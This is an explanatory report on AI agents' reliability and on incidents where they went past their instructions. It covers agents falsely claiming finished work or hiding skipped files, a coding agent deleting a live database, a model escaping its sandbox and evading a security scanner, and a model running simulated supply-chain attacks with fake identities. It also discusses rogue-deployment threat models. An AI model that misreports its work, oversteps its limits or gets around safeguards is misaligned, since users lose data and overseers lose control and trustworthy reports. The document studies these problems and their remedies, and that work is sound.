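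METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, on which agents improve fastest, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better. The result also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a little-known site, reports that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's rise came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the rise. Their finding is compatible with METR's finding on training compute if the extra money went to other things, such as staff and experiments.

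### What a doubling would require

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' labour is only one input to progress, so doubling the overall rate of progress through AI assistance would take a much larger gain in labour. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the full report.

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by improvements in method that make the same compute go further. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add up. If each used to supply half the growth and compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
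2. Better methods come from labour and from experiments, which need compute of their own. Cotra assumes that both matter equally and that the rate of discovery is √(*L* × *E*), where *L* is labour and *E* is compute for experiments. If *E* grows only at its old rate, the boost to labour has to be the square of the boost to discovery, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Sustaining the higher pace for several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

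Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model gave a similar number. On average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because they came from informal polls and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company.

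The second step depends heavily on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If labour and experiments substituted for each other as poorly as code and human work do in Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software development, no amount of AI labour alone could double or triple the rate of discovery. Either substitution is easier in research than in software development, or AI also saves compute by helping people choose better experiments, or more of the acceleration has other causes. The public version of METR's report does not provide enough information to tell which.

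### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose the removals. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress, and points out that OpenAI has published far more about its agents' results.

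Because of the redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgment much more for the 80% than for the doubling. The acceleration rests partly on published benchmark scores, and outsiders can argue about how to fit them. But according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

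Anthropic also publishes an automation index. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure is a share of work rather than a success rate, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. It is consistent with what staff told METR, since Claude can lead a quarter of the work while most of the speed-up comes from helping people with the rest. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates Anthropic's data to Claude leading its internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps near-full automation by the end of that year. This extends a short series a long way, which is especially doubtful if the tasks that agents have taken over so far were the easiest to hand over.

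## Whether agents know when they have failed or should ask

An agent that often fails is much easier to use if it warns people about its failures. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and completes 65. If it flags 20% of its failures, it warns about 7 of the 35 failed tasks and hands over the other 28 as finished. Its user has 93 results that look good, but 28 of them (30%) are wrong. If the same agent flags 80% of its failures, only 7 of the 72 results that look good (10%) are wrong. An agent that flags only 20% would have to complete about 88 of the 100 tasks to reach the same 10%.

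Real agents also give false alarms, which means that they flag good work. The table adds these to the example.

| Failures flagged | Good results flagged | Results handed over as good | Wrong results among them | Flagged results to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 93 | 28 (30%) | 7 |
| 80% | none | 72 | 7 (10%) | 28 |
| 80% | 20% | 59 | 7 (12%) | 41 |
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 28 (35%) | 20 |

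An agent that flags 80% of its failures and 20% of its good results causes 34 more checks per 100 results than one that flags 20% of its failures and no good results, but it prevents 21 silent failures. The extra checks are justified if one silent failure is worse than doing about 1.6 checks. Warnings don't help the user choose what to check if the agent flags good and bad work equally often, as in the last row. The user checks 20 results, and the other 80 contain the same share of errors as the full 100.

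### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers usually ask an agent for a probability of success instead of a yes-or-no warning. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the agent is right. A well-calibrated agent that gives each of 50 tasks an 80% chance completes about 40 of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, base their calibration score on the expected calibration error:

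ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*c*ᵦ − *y*ᵦ|

Researchers sort the tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across the groups, weighted by the number of tasks in each. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 50 tasks and completes 35 (70%), then states 60% on another 50 and completes 30 (60%). The gaps are 20 points and zero, and each group holds half the tasks, so the error is 10 points.

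An agent that said 65% on all 100 tasks and succeeded on 65 would have no calibration error, but its answers wouldn't help anyone decide which results to check. That requires discrimination, the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures. Researchers measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, usually counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The agent that says 90% and 60% scores about 0.55.

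### Predicting success before starting

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell to some extent which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at telling which tasks they would solve. Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

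In another experiment, overconfidence cost the models money. Researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each to solve one task. The model could decline, but if it accepted, it earned $1 for succeeding and lost $1 for failing. It also saw how its earlier contracts had turned out. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per offer.

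GPT-4.1 hardly changed how often it accepted contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth offer and began to make money, though it had become no better at telling solvable tasks from the rest. A model that is only modestly good at telling them apart can still profit if it declines often enough. For example, a model that accepts 50 of 100 contracts and can solve 30 of those 50 earns $30 and loses $20. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, so the poor results came from overestimating those chances.

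The researchers switched off the models' private reasoning in both experiments so that a model could not solve the task before estimating its chances. The results are therefore less informative about agents that reason before they act.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks, 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did each repair, and another agent running on the same model estimated at several points how likely the repair was to succeed. Before the repair began, the estimating agent could read the code but not run it. Each cell in the table gives the average estimate, followed by the discrimination score.

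| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| After the repair, asked whether it was correct | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
| After the repair, told to look for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |
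| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, so some of this overconfidence may come from tests that rejected good repairs. But that can't explain all of it, because even if the tests had rejected a correct repair on every broken task, GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate would have been about 65%, below the 73% estimate for its finished work.

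In all three models, estimates made before the repair distinguished successful repairs from failed ones slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished repair did. The differences are small enough to be chance, but a repair that looks plausible may reassure a reviewer even when it is wrong. On one task, the agent initially estimated a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on a setting it could not look up. After reading the finished code, it estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

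### Noticing trouble midway

An agent that could tell partway through a task that it was failing could stop early or ask for help. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence fell mid-run in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A rule that stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would have stopped almost all of Claude's runs, including those that succeeded.

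Barkan and colleagues instead asked the working agent itself, after every tool call, how confident it was of succeeding, using 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, so at first they got better at distinguishing these from tasks they would fail. But their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they failed, and by the later steps they distinguished the two less well than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models got modestly better at this as they worked. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they don't show whether an agent doing a task is generally more optimistic than an observer, but neither found a reliable warning of failure.

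Agents sometimes see clear evidence of a fault and explain it away. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models on 69 software projects, each a series of 5 to 15 large requests on the same code. An agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from its own code from the previous one. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation specified 0. It accepted this because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of the inputs to an email command to pass a test it had written, though the official specification was in its workspace.

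### Judging finished work

*Multi-step SWE* also has the best figures on how late-2026 models judge their own finished work. Zeng and colleagues classified 2,157 of the agents' final reports and compared them with the results of tests, most of which the agents could not see.

| Model | Steps that failed | Steps reported complete that had failed | Failed steps in which the agent reported gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
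| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% | at most 37% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% | 26% |

A step counts as "reported complete" if the agent's report named no failing test or missing requirement. Across all models, steps reported complete had failed only slightly less often than steps overall (57% against 65%). Opus 5.5's reports are more useful, but a quarter of the steps it reported complete had still failed. There were also false alarms. In 27% of the steps that passed, agents either named a shortcoming or ended without a report.

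Some of the wrong reports are understandable, since failing a single hidden test can fail a whole step. But the agents seldom ran out of time, with only 12% of failed steps coming within five minutes of the limit. Many agents stopped once their own tests passed, though such tests can contain the same mistakes as the code. In successful runs, agents more often checked the program against something independent, such as the original application or an official test suite.

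A silent failure is especially harmful in a chain of steps, because the next step builds on it. Agents passed 70% of steps that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure. Part of this difference must come from some projects being harder than others. Zeng and colleagues propose a comparison in which each step starts from correct code, which would show how much damage earlier errors do.

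### Reports that contradict the agent's own record

An agent can't be sure of passing a test it has never seen, but its record shows which files it opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for instance to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fitted in each model's context window, and the researchers asked the agents to explain how much they had covered. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. They also planted faults in the files to see which the agents would find.

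| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted faults it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw at least a line of every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most faults, but their users knew the review was incomplete. In 80% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either hid the gap or falsely claimed to have read everything. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to all work, because they made the file collections large and scattered after simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly with Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

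Agents also misreport their work outside file reviews. In the AppWorld test, agents carry out errands in simulated personal apps, and a database records what they did. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signal completion claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of problems that users reported, classifies 679 cases (10.3%) as agents misreporting what they had done. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged. These complaints can't show how often agents misreport, since people rarely write about accurate reports. Checking only whether a task succeeded also misses some false reports, because an agent can succeed and still misdescribe what it observed or what its files contain (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*,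 2026).

### Asking when instructions are unclear

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most data on how often agents ask for clarification, drawn from half a million Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), and experienced users in about 9%.

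| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
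| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but these data don't show whether Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic says that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may have prompted some of them. A third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and some of these may be cases in which Claude should have asked. To measure whether agents know when to ask, researchers would have to give them both clear and unclear requests, and count needless questions as well as wrong guesses.

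Whether a question is worth asking depends on how long it takes to answer and how much time it is likely to save. Suppose answering takes the user five minutes, and a wrong guess means an hour of rework. Asking saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is more than 5/60, or about 8%. An agent that believes it has a 95% chance of guessing right will go ahead without asking. If its real chance is 75%, guessing leads to an average of 15 minutes of rework, three times as long as answering the question would take. An overconfident agent will therefore ask too rarely, even if it correctly estimates how long the answer and the rework would take.

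An agent can also ask too many questions. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers run at least 16 agents at once. If each agent asked one question an hour, a researcher running 16 would get one about every four minutes. A question asked at midnight can stop the work until morning. Frequent requests can also make people answer less carefully, as Claude Code's approval requests seem to have done. When a choice is easy to reverse, an agent can pick the more likely interpretation, carry on, and state the assumption at the top of its report.

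### Whether self-assessment improves as fast as success

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Calibration, or how closely confidence matches the actual success rate, improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Claude. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench, which simulates a customer service desk. It did not improve on the more varied GAIA questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

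Calibration can improve because the agent succeeds more often. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task has a calibration error of 55 points when it succeeds 35% of the time and 5 points when it succeeds 85% of the time. Its error falls even though it has learned nothing about its limits. Faulty tests can also make an agent look overconfident by marking its correct answers wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed 24 tasks with known errors from τ-bench's original 50, the models' calibration scores rose.

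The discrimination results are therefore better evidence, and suggest that agents' self-assessment is improving more slowly than their success at tasks. Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models in the Claude or GPT families reported incomplete reviews more honestly. In *Multi-step SWE*, the two models that passed the most steps also flagged the most failures, but both come from Anthropic. Strong models from other companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, flagged at most 37% of their failures. Astra also presented a fault in its own set-up as a finding when it ran an experiment for Epoch AI. Differences in training may therefore affect self-assessment more than general ability does.

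### Why training may reward a claim of completion

Suppose that during reinforcement learning, a grader gives the model 1 point for work it marks as complete and 0 for anything else, and it misses 30% of false claims of completion. When the model has failed, a false claim then scores 0.3 points on average, while admitting failure scores 0. A better grader reduces this advantage, but the advantage disappears only if the grader catches every false claim or if admitting failure also scores points.

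Smyth and colleagues also consider an explanation that doesn't depend on grading mistakes. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did what it reported, training never gave it a reason to prefer doing the work over claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only later, on long or tedious tasks where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

The most direct evidence for the grading explanation comes from OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human ratings made models more convincing to the raters without making the models correspondingly more accurate. METR's finding that models cheat most on its hardest tasks fits both explanations, because claiming success stays easy as the work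 gets harder. Advani's results fit less well, since agents in that study falsely claimed success more often on easier tasks, after little exploration.

None of this proves that grading causes today's false reports. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks. The first copy's grader would see only the closing report, while the second's would see everything the agent did. If the grading explanation is right, the first copy should make more false claims.

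### Checking reports and adding reviewers

The easiest remedy is to check the agent's report against the log of its actions. Smyth and colleagues identified unread files without using a language model, and a scaffold could attach a list of such files to every review. This check would catch claims about files the agent never opened or tests it never ran, but not a careless reading of a file it did open.

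When Smyth and colleagues required agents to hand parts of a review to helper agents, the agents covered more files. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, they did not disclose the gap.

A separate reviewer catches more failures if it is told to look for bugs. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, accepting every repair that the reviewer rated at 70% or more would have let through 72% of the failed repairs with ordinary review and 45% with bug-hunting review. At those rates, the 35 failures in the 100-task example would include about 25 silent failures with ordinary review and about 16 with bug-hunting review. Bug-hunting review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary review.

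For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction to find bugs lowered the ratings of good and bad repairs by almost the same amount, so it didn't make it easier to tell which repairs to check. A simple statistical correction, fitted to past results, calibrated the ordinary ratings much better. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered the ratings of bad repairs more than those of good ones, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

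A model from another company isn't necessarily a stricter reviewer. In a small comparison of 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher than Gemini's. Agreement between models can also mislead. Before the repairs began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Advani found that language models acting as judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. Reviewers might judge better if they didn't see that message, much as Bun's reviewers worked without seeing the author's reasoning. They would still need the skill to inspect the work, which the critic in the Remote Labor Index often lacked.

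### Training agents to admit failure

Developers can also train agents to abstain, by declining a task or admitting that they could not finish it. OpenAI reported that it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, yet in Smyth and colleagues' test they gave a misleading account of 94% of their incomplete reviews. A large problem therefore remained, at least on tasks that were tedious but possible. The test can't show whether the training helped, because it included no version of these models without such training.

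Whether a model scores best by admitting failure depends on the size of the reward for admitting it. Suppose real success earns 1 point, an admission earns 0.3, and a false claim of success loses 1. If the model's estimate of the probability that its work is right is *p*, claiming success has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), which beats admitting failure only if *p* is above 65%. If the grader scores half of the false claims as successes, the threshold falls to 30%. Raising the reward for admissions to 0.8 raises the threshold to 90% with a perfect grader, but then the model scores best by giving up on work that has an 85% chance of being right. Developers therefore have to measure how often a model abandons work it could have finished, as well as how often it makes false claims.

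## Incidents in which agents went past their instructions

An agent can be good at a task, report on it honestly and still do something that nobody allowed. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent told him that a rollback would not restore the data, but he tried one and it did.

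The agent's explanation was that it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request whether or not it is true. More importantly, the freeze existed only as a written instruction, while the agent had a working connection to the live data. Replit responded by separating the databases that developers experiment on from the ones their customers use.

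OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similarly ordinary near miss. Many of an agent's file searches had got stuck and every new command hung, so the agent issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out and had no effect. Neither agent needed much skill to put a system at risk, since one careless command with broad permissions was enough.

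### OpenAI's paused model

The near miss involved a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to it, then paused that access because of what the model did.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's rules, which were to submit results on GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, was supposed to block outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a way out and then published its method.

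OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The harm was small, since OpenAI only revealed a training technique earlier than it meant to. But the disclosure couldn't be undone, whereas Lemkin's database could be restored.

The conflicting instructions partly excuse the agent, since an agent might reasonably be unsure whether its user or the contest had final authority over where to post. But the block on outside access was a clear sign that the public post was not allowed, so the conflict doesn't excuse what happened next.

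In another case, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. After a security scanner stopped its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner and wrote in its comments to the user that this was the purpose. Honest reporting would prevent many silent failures, but here it helps only if somebody reads the report in time and can stop the run.

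OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It published no rates, and a run can go differently each time it is replayed.

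OpenAI then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention by this model for several weeks. This result covers only one model at one company. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that summer that agents had intruded on outside systems during security tests.

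### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests it sometimes carried on without asking permission, and it misreported its actions more often than its predecessor.

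Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports Jain as saying that the model had improved in another respect, in that it suffered less from "model laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets difficult. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it from unauthorised actions. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so its decision to pause is better evidence of a real problem than a general warning would be. But the company was also under heavy public pressure after the summer's incidents, and the press reports give no failure rates.

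A week before the cancellation, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI has since resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI kept GPT-6.1's underlying model for further training. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which implies that it now considers the problem small enough. But OpenAI both set the standard for release and judged that the new model met it, so an outside test of whether GPT-6.2 stays within its scope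 would be better evidence than the release.

### How persistence could turn ability into risk

A weak agent gives up at a restriction, while a strong one may keep looking for a way around it. Suppose an agent tries to get past a restriction with probability *w*, makes *n* attempts, and has a chance *q* of succeeding each time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it gets past is

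*w* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*)

The table shows the result for an agent that always tries (*w* = 1). The numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

A restriction that stops 99% of attempts therefore offers little protection against an agent that keeps trying for hours. More skill raises *q* and more persistence raises *n*, so the risk grows quickly when both increase. But a developer can lower *w* by training the agent to stop at deliberate restrictions. If *w* falls fast enough, a more capable agent can be safer than a weaker one.

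The training contest is the most direct evidence that persistence matters. OpenAI reports that earlier models found no way out of the sandbox and gave up on the public submission. The comparison is fairly clean because the models faced the same task, but it is only one task, and OpenAI doesn't separate how hard the earlier models tried from how good they were at the task. AISI gave a similar explanation for the incident in its own tests, where IT Brief UK reports that it believed the agent had persistently pursued its goal by routes the operators had not foreseen.

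Persistence does not explain the damage to Lemkin's database, because the agent caused it with a single command and had no restriction to get past. Persistence is therefore one of several sources of risk.

### AISI's simulated comparison

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested three OpenAI models for AISI. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants harmful code in a program that the real target relies on. The researchers gave each model a hard security exercise and a list of the networks it was allowed to attack. To attack the target through its supply chain, the model would have to deceive software developers outside the exercise.

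Several features of the test made such attacks more likely than they would be in ordinary use:

- The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, based on real incidents.
- Most runs began with a summary of earlier work in which every attempt had failed.
- Internet access appeared to be available, though another language model simulated everything the agent touched.
- OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block attacks before they start, were off.

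GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed one, but it was tested in fewer scenarios. Astra's actions included creating false identities and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing and added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). The model's capability and apparent access were unchanged, so the clearer wording, which lowered *w* in the formula above, must account for nearly all of the drop. Although these were the worst ten scenarios, an 8% rate is still far too high to rely on the sentence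 alone.

In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. Each time it received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no person had written the reply. AISI's set-up was partly responsible, since an operator who lets a program answer every question has in effect removed the person who could refuse. Such replies are standard in tests of agents, but asking before going past its instructions makes an agent little safer if it treats any answer as approval.

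The main doubt about these results is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes gave that as a reason for going ahead. It seems to have raised the possibility more often than the older models did, which may explain part of its higher rate, though Souly and colleagues can't say how much. They point out that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one run, it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and concluded that the string was fake.

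### Why two models do not make a trend

The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% is large, but two results are too few to predict the next model's, and adding GPT-5.5 gives only three, all from one company. A change in how OpenAI trained Astra could have caused the increase, and another change could reverse it.

The measure also combines a model's willingness to attack with its ability to succeed. If both models tried to attack in 40% of runs, and Sol completed 16% of the attacks it started while Astra completed 73%, the results would match AISI's almost exactly, with no difference in willingness. These figures are invented, but something like this is plausible because many runs ended when a model got stuck at an early stage and used up its allowance. Astra is also far more skilled at attacks. In another AISI test, it took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol never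 did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). People who might be harmed have reason to care about completed attacks whatever the cause, but forecasting also requires knowing whether willingness is growing.

In another set of tests, AISI measured how often models broke the rules of a security exercise, for example by taking prohibited shortcuts. The rate did not rise steadily from one model to the next. The Decoder reports 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model had about 475 runs, as GPT-5.4 did, these differences could easily be chance.

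OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its scope, the opposite of what AISI's comparison found. OpenAI ran both models through simulated versions of tasks that its staff had given to Codex and counted serious departures from what the user wanted. The security company Socket gives the counts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

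| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed supply-chain attacks | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks | 73 (0.13%) | 34 (0.06%) |

The drop from 73 flags to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. Both findings can be right, because in most coding tasks the agent has a permitted way to finish, while AISI's scenarios began after the permitted ways had apparently failed. Astra may overstep less often in everyday work and more often when it is stuck.

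Even at the lower rate, a company that gave Astra 10,000 such tasks a day would see about six serious flags daily. The flagged actions included reading Slack messages with a credential Astra had found and changing a script so that it bypassed a safeguard on a live system. Astra drew fewer flags than Sol in total, but more for searching for credentials.

### Whether operators gave too much access

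Much of this could be the operators' fault. Replit let an experimental agent write to a live database. AISI gave its agents real internet access and switched off the filters meant to block attacks, and Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. OpenAI says nobody had told those agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed. On this view, the incidents show careless engineering more than anything new about the models, and the remedy is to limit access.

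The explanation is convincing for Lemkin's database, because an agent with no connection to the live data could not have deleted it, however badly it followed instructions. It is less convincing for OpenAI's paused model, which the company had confined to a sandbox. The sandbox had a fault, but earlier models had either failed to find it or left it alone, so an operator's precautions that are adequate for one model can fail with its successor.

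Access also doesn't explain why models behave differently under the same conditions. In the simulated comparison, all three models had the same apparent access, but their rates ranged from zero to 29.2%. In the exercise behind its real incident, which AISI ran 122 times across several models, it found unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. These counts don't give a rate for each model, since some may have had more runs than others. The other 112 runs had no such actions, despite the open connection.

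Access therefore seems to set how much damage an agent can do, while the model and its instructions affect how often it tries. After the July attack by its agents, OpenAI acted on both. It paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten isolation and network controls, and it strengthened the models' alignment training. Researchers could separate the causes better by giving the same model the same task with different levels of access and differently worded limits, then counting how often it tries to cross a limit and how often it succeeds.

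## What the limits imply for deployment

An agent that can't sustain a long plan can't sustain a long harmful one either, so its limits might reduce the risk of lasting, deliberate harm. The same limits might make accidents more likely, because people hand over work that agents can't do reliably and then miss the mistakes. An accident can happen without a long plan if the agent has access and the person overseeing it isn't watching closely.

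### Whether weak planning prevents lasting harm

The best support for the reassuring inference comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

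The reasons are similar to those for agents' failures at ordinary work. Agents completed software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an opponent, both of which a harmful plan needs if it has to survive for weeks. But METR expected this protection to weaken and thought more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

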